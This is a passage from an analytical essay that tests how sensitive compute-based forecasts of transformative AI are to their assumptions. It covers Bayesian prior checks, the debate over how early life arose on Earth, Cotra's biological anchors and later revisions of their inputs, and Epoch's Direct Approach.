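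The other half of the test fails under the clean cut. The likelihood of non-arrival is then always zero or one, and raising either to a power leaves it unchanged, so the posterior does not move. By the rule above, the modeller would conclude that the data were weak, whether non-arrival had provided 0.01 bits of information or five.

A softer likelihood fixes the test. Suppose a large enough training run still has a 10% chance of leaving the economy unchanged so far, because deployment takes time. The likelihood is then 0.1 instead of zero for compute requirements below the level reached, and non-arrival at 10^28.5 FLOP provides 0.12 bits of information instead of 0.19. Moving α from 0.5 to 2 on the likelihood now moves the median date by about seven weeks, while the same change to the prior moves it by more than ten months. At today's level of compute, the toy forecast's median date is therefore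 about six times as sensitive to the strength of the prior as to the strength of the evidence.

Power-scaling tests only part of a prior, because it changes the width of a bell curve but not its centre. Kallioinen and colleagues note that their method cannot shift a distribution, and they suggest a different transformation for that. They also caution modellers against repeatedly adjusting priors until the method's warnings stop.

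### Searching for the worst prior

The tests so far change the prior in ways the modeller picks in advance. In economics, Ho (2020), in *Global Robust Bayesian Analysis in Large Models*, instead considers every prior within a fixed information distance of the original and finds the one that changes the answer most. He applied this method to a standard model of how an economy responds to a change in interest rates. The upper edge of the model's error band was very sensitive to the prior, but the lower edge was not. The assumption about how slowly wages adjust mattered especially.

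With a width of 3 and compute of 10^28.5 FLOP, the toy forecast gives a 36% chance of arrival within three years. The same search, run over all priors within 0.19 bits of the original bell curve, gives chances from 12% to 62%. The 0.19-bit limit is how far the forecaster's beliefs shifted after seeing non-arrival.

The curves that give those extremes are unrealistic because their probability jumps abruptly at 10^28.5 and 10^31.5 FLOP, so the range is an outer limit rather than a likely error. Still, a change of opinion of 0.19 bits, the same size as the update from the data, could move the three-year chance by as much as about 25 percentage points in either direction.

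The 2026 measure from Odnoblyudova and colleagues uses the Fisher divergence, which compares how steeply two distributions rise or fall at each point and averages the result over a single set of posterior samples. Both distributions must cover the same range of values, because slopes alone don't determine how much total probability lies in each region.

Non-arrival violates that condition. The update deletes one part of the curve and multiplies the rest by a constant, which leaves the slope of the curve's logarithm unchanged. Comparing prior and posterior above the cut would therefore give a divergence of zero however much compute had passed. The measure can still compare two posteriors with the same cut. At 10^32 FLOP, changing the width from 3 to 1.5 gives a divergence sixteen times as large as changing it from 3 to 6, although the first change halves the wait and the second doubles it.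 Changes in forecast dates are therefore better measured directly.

### A case where the prior settled the answer

Astrobiologists, like compute-based forecasters, have been accused of drawing conclusions from their priors rather than from evidence. Life appeared on Earth within several hundred million years of the planet becoming habitable, and many scientists took this as a sign that life starts easily wherever conditions are right. Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, tested how much of that conclusion came from the early start and how much came from prior assumptions.

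They wanted to estimate λ, the rate at which life emerges on a planet like the early Earth, in events per billion years. They assumed that λ is constant while the planet is habitable, so the chance that life has appeared after a time t is 1 − exp(−λt).

They also had to allow for a selection effect. Intelligent life took almost four billion years to evolve on Earth. If it always takes about that long, anyone able to ask the question must live on a planet where life started early, even if early starts are rare. Spiegel and Turner therefore asked how probable Earth's early start is among planets where life started early enough for observers to evolve by now:

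likelihood = [1 − exp(−λ × Δt₁)] / [1 − exp(−λ × Δt₂)]

Here Δt₁ is the time within which life did appear, and Δt₂ is the time within which it had to appear for anyone to exist now. The likelihood approaches 1 when the rate is very high and Δt₁/Δt₂ when the rate is very low. So the data can favour high rates over low ones by at most a factor of Δt₂/Δt₁.

Nobody knows the two times precisely, so Spiegel and Turner used several scenarios. In the optimistic one, life appeared within 0.2 billion years and had 3 billion years available, which gives a factor of 15. In two conservative ones, it appeared within 0.8 billion years and had only 0.9 billion available, which gives a factor of 1.1. A hypothetical scenario in which life needed ten million years gives a factor of 300.

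They then ran each scenario with three priors, each of which might seem neutral. One spread probability evenly over the rate, one over its logarithm, and one over its inverse, the average waiting time. They also varied the lowest rate the priors allowed, from about one origin of life per 200 stars down to one in the observable universe.

For the optimistic scenario, with rates from 0.001 to 1,000 per billion years, the next table gives the probability that the rate is below one per billion years, which would mean that life starts slowly.

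| Prior spread evenly over | Before the data | After the data |
|---|---|---|
| The rate | 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| The logarithm of the rate | 50% | about 12% |
| The waiting time | 99.9% | above 98% |

With the first and last priors, the posterior followed the prior almost exactly. A forecaster using one would be sure that life starts easily, and a forecaster using the other would be sure that it does not, with or without the evidence. The data changed the result noticeably only with the logarithmic prior, which still left about a one-in-eight chance of a slow process. Allowing lower minimum rates raised that chance. In the conservative scenarios, the data hardly changed the result even with the logarithmic prior.

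Spiegel and Turner also examined a 2002 analysis by Lineweaver and Davis, which had found that life's early appearance on Earth points strongly to life being common. They traced this result to the way the analysis set up the problem. It was not explicitly Bayesian, but its method amounted to a prior spread evenly over the probability of life arising within a billion years. For low rates, that prior is the same as the one in the first row of the table.

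This test was decisive because the priors gave opposite conclusions, yet each came from an idea of neutrality, so none could be dismissed as an extreme choice made to break the model. The likelihood formula also explained the disagreement. The likelihood is flat at both ends, so the posterior keeps the shape of the prior there. The likelihood of AI not having arrived yet is similarly flat for every compute requirement above the amount reached, so the posterior keeps the prior's shape in that range too.

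### What the replies changed

Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, accepted that the posterior depends on the prior and tried to avoid this problem. Spiegel and Turner had used fixed values for the time intelligence takes to evolve, whereas Kipping treated it as a second unknown and estimated both unknowns together. He also showed that Spiegel and Turner's preferred logarithmic prior is not neutral either, because its results depend on an arbitrary choice of lowest rate.

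He proposed asking instead what fraction of many reruns of Earth's history would produce life. He put his prior on that fraction, using a standard rule from the statistician Harold Jeffreys. The resulting prior favours neither optimists nor pessimists and needs no arbitrary limits.

His main result avoids a prior on the rate. He compared two hypotheses, that life starts much faster than it appeared on Earth or much slower, rather than computing a posterior over all rates. The fast hypothesis predicts the data better by a factor of at least 2.8 using the earliest undisputed microfossils, and 8.7 using disputed carbon traces in 4.1-billion-year-old crystals. Kipping repeated the calculation in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (2025) after another team dated the last common ancestor of all living things to 4.2 billion years ago. The factor rose to 13, past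 the conventional threshold of 10 for strong evidence. He notes that the new date may be wrong, and that planets like the early Earth may be rare.

Two people with different priors can agree that the data multiply the odds of a fast start by 13 and still disagree about how likely a fast start is. Someone who starts at even odds ends at 93%, while someone who starts at 1,000 to 1 against ends at about 77 to 1 against.

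Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, conclude more cautiously that life's early appearance on Earth does not rule out very low rates of abiogenesis. They show that the competing likelihood formulas are compatible and differ in which facts count as data and which as background, such as the age at which observers appeared. They also agree with Spiegel and Turner that the 2002 result depended on an unintentionally informative prior.

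Compute-based forecasters cannot use Kipping's approach if their only data is that transformative AI has not arrived. His data favour one hypothesis over another because an early start is more likely under a fast process than a slow one. Non-arrival at 10^28.5 FLOP is equally likely whether the requirement is 10^30 or 10^40 FLOP, so the Bayes factor between them is exactly 1. Non-arrival can rule out low requirements, but it cannot change the relative probabilities of the rest. Separating those requires a different kind of data, such as signs that AI systems are getting closer to doing transformative work.

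### Evidence that leaves no trace

Every tool in this section compares a distribution from before the data with one from after. This works only if the first distribution doesn't already reflect the data being measured. Barnett's requirement distribution already reflected a scaling law and the release of GPT-4. Those observations probably shaped his forecast more than any later evidence, but a comparison that starts from his distribution counts their contribution as zero bits.

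A prior can also absorb some of the evidence from non-arrival. With a width of 6, non-arrival at 10^28.5 FLOP provides 0.47 bits in total. If the forecaster had already allowed for non-arrival at 10^25 when drawing the curve, the tool measures only the remaining 0.29 bits, because about 40% of the information is already in the prior. A low information gain may therefore mean that the forecaster ignored the evidence or that they had already included it in the prior.

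Data that is already known can seem to add nothing to a prior. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence, after a 1980 argument by Clark Glymour. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (Whitmire, 2025) illustrates it with a coin that has landed heads three times. Someone who treats the three heads as a known fact gives them a probability of one whether or not the coin is fair, and so wrongly learns nothing from them. The remedy is to ask how probable three heads were before anyone tossed the coin, which is 1/8 if the coin is fair and higher if it favours heads.

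The remedy works for coins because everyone agrees that the probability is 1/8. Whitmire applies it to the origin of life by asking how probable life on Earth was before it began. He assumes that the probability is close to one if life starts easily and below one in ten if it does not, and gets odds of more than 10 to 1 for an easy start. That result comes mostly from the assumed probabilities. Brewer and colleagues reason differently from the existence of observers and find that it rules out only hypotheses under which observers would be unlikely to exist anywhere. To apply the remedy to the compute requirement, we would have to know what Barnett would have believed if he had never seen a language model, which nobody knows, including him.

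Comparing the distribution with a baseline of complete ignorance, instead of using the forecaster's history, would count all the evidence, but the result depends heavily on which baseline is used. If the baseline spreads probability evenly over every OOM from 10^22 to 10^42 FLOP, Barnett's bell curve is about 0.7 bits away from it. If the baseline covers twice as many OOM, the distance is 1.7 bits. Each further doubling of the range adds another bit, even though the forecast has not changed.

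If the baseline instead spreads its probability evenly over FLOP, up to the same limit of 10^42, 90% of that probability falls between 10^41 and 10^42. Barnett's curve is then 28 bits from this baseline. Spiegel and Turner had the same problem when they studied how easily life starts. An even spread over the rate and an even spread over the waiting time gave opposite conclusions.

Kipping's neutral prior does not solve this either. The Jeffreys rule builds a prior from how quickly the probability of the data changes as the unknown changes. Under the clean cut, the probability of non-arrival jumps from zero to one at a single point and is constant everywhere else, so the rule gives no usable prior. A likelihood that changed smoothly would give the rule a slope to use, but the modeller would have to invent that slope.

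The best substitute is a dated distribution published before the data in question existed. It won't measure everything that went into the forecast, but nobody can add the evidence to it afterwards. Cotra's 2020 distribution is one of the few that qualify, since she published it more than two years before GPT-4.

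## Tests on the biological anchors forecast

Cotra finished her requirement distribution in mid-2020, about a month after OpenAI released GPT-3, and published the spreadsheet with it. Several people, including Cotra, have put different numbers into the spreadsheet.

### Six anchors and their weights

The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, so Cotra asked how much computation it took to "train" one. Because the answer depends on what counts as training, she gave six answers, which she called biological anchors, and put a weight on each.

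| Anchor | Comparison | Median requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A network with the brain's processing power, with feedback within 1,000 seconds | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | The same processing power, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | As short horizon, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
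| Long horizon | As short horizon, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | What all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The last 10% covers the possibility that all six anchors are far too low. Two of the weights differ between published copies. Epoch AI's illustrated summary of the report gives 15% to the short horizon and 20% to the long one.

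The "horizon" is roughly how much data a model must process before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. Cotra measured it in subjective seconds, where one subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person takes in during one second. A language model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, while a model that learns to run a research project might not get any for weeks.

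Cotra built each anchor by making an estimate from biology, adjusting it in light of machine learning, and deciding how much weight it deserved. The lifetime anchor started at about 10^27 FLOP. She raised it tenfold, partly because engineers rarely match nature's efficiency and partly because 10^27 implied a good chance that AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for playing StarCraft, had used enough compute to be transformative. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that an average ancestor computed as much as a nematode worm and that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time.

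The forecast used data in its estimates of the brain's processing speed and in the scaling laws for how much data a network of a given size needs. The horizon was not set from data, though it spans nine OOM across the three neural-network anchors and Cotra named it as her largest source of uncertainty. The weights were pure judgement, and they matter a great deal. The six medians, weighted as in the table, have a standard deviation of 3.1 OOM, which is as wide as Barnett's whole distribution even before allowing for uncertainty within each anchor. Cotra's combined curve gives noticeable probability to everything from 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP.

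Cotra assumes that the price of compute halves every 2.5 years until it has fallen by six orders of magnitude. She also assumes that spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP, and that better algorithms halve the compute required every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. The resulting probability that somebody can afford to train a transformative model is 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

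Cotra also ran the spreadsheet with conservative and aggressive settings. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, the conservative run put the median at 2100, almost half a century later than her best guess. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy had written that every way of running the analysis pointed to transformative AI this century. Barnett, who wrote the comment before he made his own forecast, replied that this was correct "by the slimmest of margins". Runs like these show how much the date can change when several settings change together, but they can't show which setting caused the change.

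### Keeping one anchor

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, claims that the choice of anchors hardly matters. He says the model's estimates "barely change" if only the most plausible anchor is kept, a brain-like network with a horizon of hours to days. He gives no figures, but the published medians and weights allow a rough check.

He keeps only the medium-horizon anchor. The lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors lie below it and together have 35% of the weight. The long-horizon and evolution anchors and the leftover 10% lie above it and also total 35%. Dropping equal weight from both sides leaves the median about where it was.

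The anchors overlap, so the check needs a small model. In this model, each anchor is a bell curve with a width of two orders of magnitude. The largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025, as Cotra assumed, and each dollar buys 4 × 10^17 FLOP. Prices and spending then follow her trends, and better algorithms halve the compute requirement every 2.75 years, the middle of her range. Effective compute grows by a factor of about 2.4 a year until spending reaches its cap in the early 2040s, and about 1.7 a year after that.

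| Anchors kept | Median requirement | Year compute reaches it | Chance by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, with the table's weights | 10^34.8 | 2046 | 5% |
| All, with Epoch AI's weights | 10^35.1 | 2048 | 5% |
| Medium horizon only | 10^34.5 | 2045 | 0.3% |
| Short horizon only | 10^32 | 2037 | 7% |
| Long horizon only | 10^37 | 2055 | almost 0 |

This rebuild gives a date about six years earlier than Cotra's 2052 because it leaves out details such as her limits on algorithmic progress. The differences between rows are more reliable than the dates.

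Replacing all six anchors with the medium horizon alone moves the median by one to three years, so Alexander is right about the median. He is wrong about the early tail, because the chance of transformative AI by 2030 falls from 5% to 0.3%. The chance that the requirement exceeds 10^40 FLOP also falls, from 18% to 0.3%. In the rebuild, switching from the short horizon to the long one moves the date by 18 years, which contradicts his argument that the gaps between horizons hardly matter when compute has to grow by twelve orders of magnitude. The choice of horizon seems unimportant only because Cotra's weights balance the horizons against each other.

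### Inputs from a forecasting tournament

Another test kept Cotra's compute requirement but replaced her trends in compute supply. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) drew 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 experts in fields related to existential risk. Three of its questions covered the supply side of Cotra's forecast: the future price of computing, the cost of the largest AI training run, and the efficiency of training on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test.

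Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, converted the median answers into starting values and doubling times and entered them in Cotra's spreadsheet. With the superforecasters' figures, the chance that somebody can afford the required compute is 35% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Interpolating between those dates puts the median near 2088, compared with Cotra's 2052. Both runs use the same distribution for the compute requirement, so the whole delay of more than 35 years comes from the growth assumptions.

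Cotra had lowered her rate of algorithmic progress to account for the difference between narrow and transformative tasks, but the tournament's figures did not include this correction. When Hadshar added a rough correction as a check, the output hardly changed. The long extrapolation is a weaker part of the design, because the tournament's questions covered ImageNet efficiency only up to 2030 and the test applied the implied rate until 2100.

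The tournament forecasts used as replacement inputs were also inaccurate by the time Hadshar compared them with Epoch AI's 2023 estimates of chip prices and training costs. The forecasters had made them two years after Cotra made hers, and for a nearer date. GPT-4 finished training in 2022 and cost more than the median forecaster expected any training run to cost by the end of 2024.

The tournament included no question about the compute requirement, but the forecasters' other answers suggest that they didn't accept Cotra's distribution. In the main tournament, the superforecasters' median chance of economic growth above 15% by 2100, roughly what transformative AI would bring, was 2.75%. With their own inputs, Cotra's model gives a 60% chance that the compute for transformative AI will be affordable by then. The economy could take longer to transform, but deployment delays are unlikely to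 explain such a large gap. Most of the disagreement must lie in parts of the model that the test kept fixed.

Kokotajlo has reported the reverse experiment. He kept Cotra's growth inputs, changed only the requirement distribution to one he found reasonable, and got a median of about 2030. In the rebuild, a median of 2030 needs a requirement centred near 10^29 FLOP, almost six OOM below Cotra's. Together, the two experiments move the median from 2030 to the late 2080s, using only assumptions within the range of opinions that serious forecasters held in 2022.

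### Hobbhahn's settings

Marius Hobbhahn, now at the evaluation group Apollo Research, changed both sides of the model in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022). He chose a best-guess and an aggressive set of settings, then gave a personal view that allowed for factors outside the model, such as wars and pandemics.

| | Cotra 2020 | Best guess | Aggressive | Personal view |
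|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms halve the requirement every | 2–3.5 years | 1.3–1.6 years | 1–1.3 years | 1.3–1.6 years |
| Compute price halves every | 2.5 years | 2.8 years | 2.5 years | 3 years |
| Processing power needed, relative to the brain | 10 times | 0.3 times | 0.1 times | 0.6 times |
| Weight on lifetime and short horizon | 25% | 34% | 56% | 40% |
| Weight on evolution and genome | 20% | 4% | 4% | 6% |
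| 10th percentile | 2032 | 2025 | before 2025 | 2028 |
| Median | 2052 | 2036 | 2032 | 2041 |
| 75th percentile | 2085 | 2052 | 2038 | 2058 |

His reasons for lowering the requirement were mostly arguments rather than evidence. He argued that evolution had to build a brain that could learn from little data on little energy, and that engineers don't face these limits in the same form. He also thought that the genome comparison was implausible, and that gradient descent, the method developers use to train networks, was far more efficient than evolutionary search. His case for faster algorithms relied more on evidence, since language models seemed to be improving faster than the vision models Cotra had used.

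In the rebuilt model, Hobbhahn's requirement settings alone move the median from 2046 to about 2040, and so do his growth settings alone. Both together give 2036, the year he reports, but the match is partly luck because the rebuild's starting median is six years earlier than Cotra's original. About half of his revision therefore comes from judgements about brains and evolution that no trend could check.

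Hobbhahn kept a single value for each halving time within a run. He thought this made the model overconfident and that distributions that change over time would be better, but he did not build that version. Instead, he widened his personal view by hand, putting the 10th percentile three years later than in his best guess, the median five years later and the 75th percentile six years later. The adjustment is mostly a delay, and it makes the early tail thinner.

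He says he collected his disagreements first and only then found that they shortened the forecast. Only one lengthened it: he expected slower hardware progress than Cotra did. He withdrew that disagreement in December 2023, because estimates of chip progress are higher when they account for the low-precision arithmetic used in AI training. By then his median was 2030 or earlier, sooner than even his aggressive settings had given a year before.

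### Ten to a hundred years

In a comment, Barnett asked what the model had added to what people already believed. Before 2020, he thought that transformative AI was "very roughly 10 to 100 years away". He argued that once uncertainty in the trends is properly accounted for, Cotra's report barely narrows that range, although it is evidence against the view that transformative AI will take centuries.

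We can compare his earlier view with her result by treating "10 to 100 years" as an 80% interval starting in 2020 and assuming that the waiting time follows a lognormal distribution.

| | "10 to 100 years" | Cotra's model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2030 | 10% | 8% |
| Chance by 2050 | 48% | 47% |
| Chance by 2100 | 85% | 78% |
| Median | 2052 | 2052 |

The information gain from the first column to the second is about 0.03 bits over the four periods these dates define. Barnett gave only a rough range, and the columns would match less closely under another reading of it. Even so, a forecaster who started with the first column's probabilities could have read more than 200 pages and ended with almost the same ones, before adding any of the uncertainty Barnett wanted.

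Someone who started with a different view would still have learned more from the model, and its explicit inputs can be corrected if they prove wrong, which isn't possible with a hunch. Barnett's criticism was about how much the model should change readers' views. In a later exchange, he suggested that people expecting transformative AI before 2100 were treating the evidence as if it multiplied the odds by about six, when a factor of two was closer to its real strength. Starting from even odds, a factor of six gives a probability of 86% and a factor of two gives 67%.

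Barnett wanted a later forecast because he gave only a 20% chance that hardware progress would speed up robustly within 20 years and stay fast for another 30. Kokotajlo replied that the forecast should also give more probability to early dates. This mattered most for algorithmic progress. In the rebuilt model, assuming that algorithms improve threefold a year raises the chance of transformative AI by 2030 from 5% to 28%. Someone in 2020 who gave that rate a 20% chance, and Cotra's rate the other 80%, would have put the chance by 2030 at 10%, without changing the distribution of compute requirements.

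### Growth rates in hindsight

In his 2026 review, Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, while Crox measured a factor of 10.7, about three times as high. The long-run settings in both models were lower than 3.6, at about 2.4 for Cotra and 2.5 for Davidson.

The forecast date depends heavily on how fast compute grows. Alexander puts the gap between GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP and the requirement at twelve OOM. If compute grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, it covers that gap in 2051, close to Cotra's own median. At a factor of 3.6 it does so in 2041, and at 10.7 in 2031.

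Most of the error came from algorithms, the input Cotra admitted spending the least time on. She had relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's 2020 study of image classifiers, which retrained six leading models released between 2012 and 2019. The study found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 model, had fallen 44-fold. This meant that the compute requirement halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times a year. Cotra slowed the rate to roughly 1.3 times a year because researchers could optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not yet for a transformative task. She warned that there was "massive room for judgment" in the size of this adjustment.

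Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress was 0.36 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year below the threefold annual gain that Epoch AI later found. Her adjustment to the measured rate accounts for about 30% of the shortfall. The other 70% came from the data, which measured progress in matching AlexNet's performance, by then an easy target. Later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can vary tenfold between easy tasks and the hardest ones. So the forecast's largest error was in an input based on a published measurement, which was accurate for a task that turned out to be unrepresentative.

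Alexander thinks a formal sensitivity analysis in 2020 would plausibly have caught this if Cotra had entered the trends as distributions. The rule of thumb for variance supports this view. The rebuilt requirement distribution is about 3.7 orders of magnitude (OOM) wide, leaving out the final 10%, and compute had to grow by 12 OOM. Growth would therefore have been the larger source of uncertainty for anyone whose uncertainty about the growth rate exceeded about 31%. The actual rate, in OOM a year, was 85% above the one that Alexander attributes to Cotra and Davidson.

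According to Alexander's account of the test's best-known result, Davidson's model, which had a median of 2043, gives 2030 when Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers. This account leaves out a step. Crox started from 2040, the date produced by Davidson's chosen settings. The measured growth rates alone moved the date to late 2034, his lower requirement alone moved it to 2032, and both together moved it to late 2028. He then slowed the growth of compute and algorithms to allow for financial limits, and got an average of about 2030 across scenarios that ran from 2026 to 2035.

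Measured inputs therefore brought the date forward by five or six years. The rest of the shift comes from the lower requirement, which depends on Crox's 2.5% estimate of what late-2024 systems could automate. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a newer forecast partly by Kokotajlo, likewise reports that updated versions of Davidson's model give medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. It also reports that Davidson had used Cotra's method to set his requirement.

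In the Open Philanthropy report that introduced Davidson's framework, correcting the estimate of software progress changes effective compute and therefore the forecast date. This makes it easy to mistake a test of growth for a test of the whole forecast, but measurements of growth don't test the estimate of how much compute is required. The rebuild shows what remains uncertain after growth is corrected.

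| Requirement | Year reached, Cotra's algorithmic rate | Year reached, threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, 10^32 | 2037 | 2029 |
| All anchors, 10^34.8 | 2046 | 2032 |
| Long horizon, 10^37 | 2055 | 2035 |

Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress moves the overall median 14 years earlier, which supports Alexander's remark that algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to today's expectations. Faster growth also narrows the gap between the horizons from 18 years to under seven. An error in the compute requirement now shifts the forecast by fewer years than before, but the measurements are not evidence for one row over another.

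Alexander credits the model because 2030 matches current opinion. But that opinion is itself a forecast, and compute-based models helped to form it. He acknowledges that averaging the anchors may have given roughly the right value by luck.

### What later training runs say about the anchors

If software has improved threefold a year, repeating Grok 4's training run with the algorithms of late 2026 would be equivalent to using roughly 5 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Updating on the non-arrival of transformative AI removes everything below that level from Cotra's distribution over the compute required.

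The rebuilt forecast loses 7% of its probability, an information gain of 0.11 bits. The lifetime anchor's weight falls from 5% to 1%. Every other anchor keeps nearly all its probability, and the medium-horizon anchor's weight rises from 30% to 32%. The median compute requirement rises by about 0.4 orders of magnitude, which delays the forecast by less than five months at today's growth rate. Over the same six years, the measurement of algorithmic progress brought the forecast forward by 14 years.

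Evidence about the horizon could be more informative, because the three anchors with the most weight differ in their horizons. Alexander uses tests by METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. By early 2026, AI systems could do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take an hour, and nobody had called the result transformative. He concludes that this rules out a horizon of seconds. He thinks a horizon of years is also unlikely, since most human projects take less than a year or can be split into parts that do.

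His argument treats two quantities as one. METR measures the length of the tasks a finished model can perform, while Cotra's horizon is the amount of data a developer needs to judge a change during training. If developers reached hour-long tasks through training that used little compute and quick feedback, that would be a reason to give more weight to the short horizon, because long feedback loops would have turned out to be unnecessary. Without a likelihood for METR's results under each anchor, the same observation can raise or lower the estimated compute requirement.

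### Cotra's own revision

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. She raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%, and gave 60% by 2050. The period over which her probability rose from 10% to 60% shrank from 32 years to 24.

Cotra listed her reasons for shortening her timelines roughly in order of importance. The first was that she had lowered the bar for a transformative model. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought that automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems would quickly develop the remaining capabilities. Her second reason followed from the first. She had assumed that a transformative model must learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which would require long training horizons,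 but she no longer thought the first transformative models would need to learn that efficiently. She therefore put explicit weight on an anchor close to a language model scaled up to the size of a brain.

New observations played a smaller part in Cotra's revision. Deep learning had kept improving with scale, but she had already given an 80% chance that it would work, so this changed her forecast only modestly. Some benchmark scores had risen faster than forecasters predicted. She also found that she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, which is equivalent to about two and a half years at the growth rate she had assumed. Her remaining reason was that she had changed her model to include profitable AI products attracting more research money and AI speeding up the research.

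Cotra calculated that raising her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35% means treating everything she had seen and thought since 2020 as about three times more likely if transformative AI arrives by then than if it doesn't. She didn't separate the effect of observations from that of arguments. The order of her list suggests that the arguments contributed more, and they mainly affected the requirement.

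Cotra also described pressures on her judgement. Large changes to her forecast might make her earlier work look unreasonable, which could lead her to update too slowly. Most of her friends and colleagues already expected AI soon, and for two years she had heard constant criticism that her forecast was too late and very little that it was too early.

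## Tests on Epoch's Direct Approach

After criticising Cotra's report, Barnett built an alternative with Tamay Besiroglu, his colleague at Epoch AI. Their Direct Approach (2023) starts from the measured errors of language models instead of comparisons with the brain. If fitting a model to data can keep judgement out of a distribution of compute requirements, it should do so here.

### From prediction errors to FLOP

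Language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. In 2022 DeepMind researchers trained more than 400 of them and fitted a formula to their errors. People call it the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model DeepMind built with it:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average error per token, N its number of parameters (adjustable weights) and D the number of tokens in its training data. E is the error that would remain with infinite N and D. Barnett and Besiroglu interpret E as the unpredictability of text itself. The other two terms add up to the model's excess error, R, which shrinks as developers use more compute.

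To connect R to transformative AI, they imagine a judge who reads scientific writing and has to decide whether an expert or a model produced it. If the judge can't tell over a long enough text, they count the model as competent at science, and they expect cheap automated science to transform the economy. R is also the average amount of evidence that each token gives an ideal judge, one who applies Bayes' rule perfectly. A judge who starts undecided and stops at 90% certainty needs about 1.76/R tokens. People need more text than that, so the model multiplies by a slowdown factor φ:

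k = φ × 1.76 / R

Here k is the length of text that a human expert needs. The forecaster chooses k and φ, solves for R, and uses the scaling law to find the combination of N and D that reduces the error to R with the least compute.

Epoch AI gives k an 80% interval from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. The middle is near 21,000, the length of almost four average scientific papers. The median slowdown is 53. With these two middle values, a model must reach an excess error of 0.0044, which takes about 10^35 FLOP. Taken literally, that training run would need 5 × 10^18 tokens of data. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Epoch AI estimate that all public human text amounts to about 300 trillion tokens, so the run would need about 16,000 times that amount. Nobody has checked the scaling law anywhere near that size.

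Error falls slowly with compute, so small changes to the judge greatly change the compute requirement. At the fitted exponents, making the text ten times longer raises the requirement by 6.5 orders of magnitude, and making the slowdown factor ten times larger lowers it by the same amount.

### Fitted inputs and polled inputs

The scaling law came from experiments, but both judge parameters came from an internal poll of Epoch AI's staff, who anchored the text length to the length of a typical paper. Epoch AI calls the slowdown factor perhaps the most subjective parameter in the model, because it has no reliable data on how quickly trained judges can spot a model's writing.

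The 6.5 OOM rule gives a first-order estimate of how much each input contributes to the width of the requirement distribution, before any adjustment.

| Input | Origin | Spread it causes (OOM) | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of text, k | Staff poll | 5.2 | 42% |
| Slowdown factor, φ | Staff poll | 4.6 | 33% |
| Exponents α and β | Fitted to experiments | 4.1 | 25% |

The total width is about 8 OOM, and three-quarters of the variance comes from the polls.

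The forecaster Nuño Sempere liked the approach but objected to the slowdown factor. In *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), he points out that judges who knew they updated too slowly could correct for it. He thinks people are more likely to make errors, sometimes reading evidence backwards. He also doubts that evidence arrives evenly, since a model might write almost perfectly and then give itself away with one obvious mistake. He describes the forecast as conditional on the scaling laws continuing, and as an upper bound because a model could become transformative before it could pass as a scientist.

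An experiment that Barnett and Besiroglu describe could replace the polled slowdown with a measured one. Their formula implies that an ideal judge would need about 11 tokens to identify a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. Human experts would need about 110 tokens if the slowdown is 10, and about 3,300 if it is 290. Both slowdowns are within the polled range, and a trial with a few dozen judges could tell them apart. If the slowdown were 10, the compute requirement would rise by 4.7 OOM.

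### The update for non-arrival

About 11% of a bell curve centred on 10^35 with a width of 8 OOM lies below 10^25 FLOP, the size of the largest training run in 2023. Epoch AI lowers the probability of such values with an explicit Bayesian update. It treats the arrival of transformative AI as a Poisson process, the standard model for events that happen at random at some average rate. The rate depends on the size C of the largest training run and on the requirement T:

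arrivals expected per year = (C/T)^0.3

When the largest run equals the requirement, the model expects one arrival a year. Since 10^0.3 is almost exactly 2, each tenfold increase in compute doubles the rate. Epoch AI then enters three observations: eight years at 10^17 FLOP, two years at 10^23 and one year at 10^25, all without transformative AI. The probability of that record is

likelihood = exp(−[8 × (10^17/T)^0.3 + 2 × (10^23/T)^0.3 + 1 × (10^25/T)^0.3])

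If the requirement is 10^25, the three terms are 0.03, 0.50 and 1, and the likelihood is exp(−1.53), or 22%. The eight years at 10^17 contribute almost nothing.

| If the requirement were | Probability of no arrival by 2023 |
|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 0.2% |
| 10^25 | 22% |
| 10^27 | 68% |
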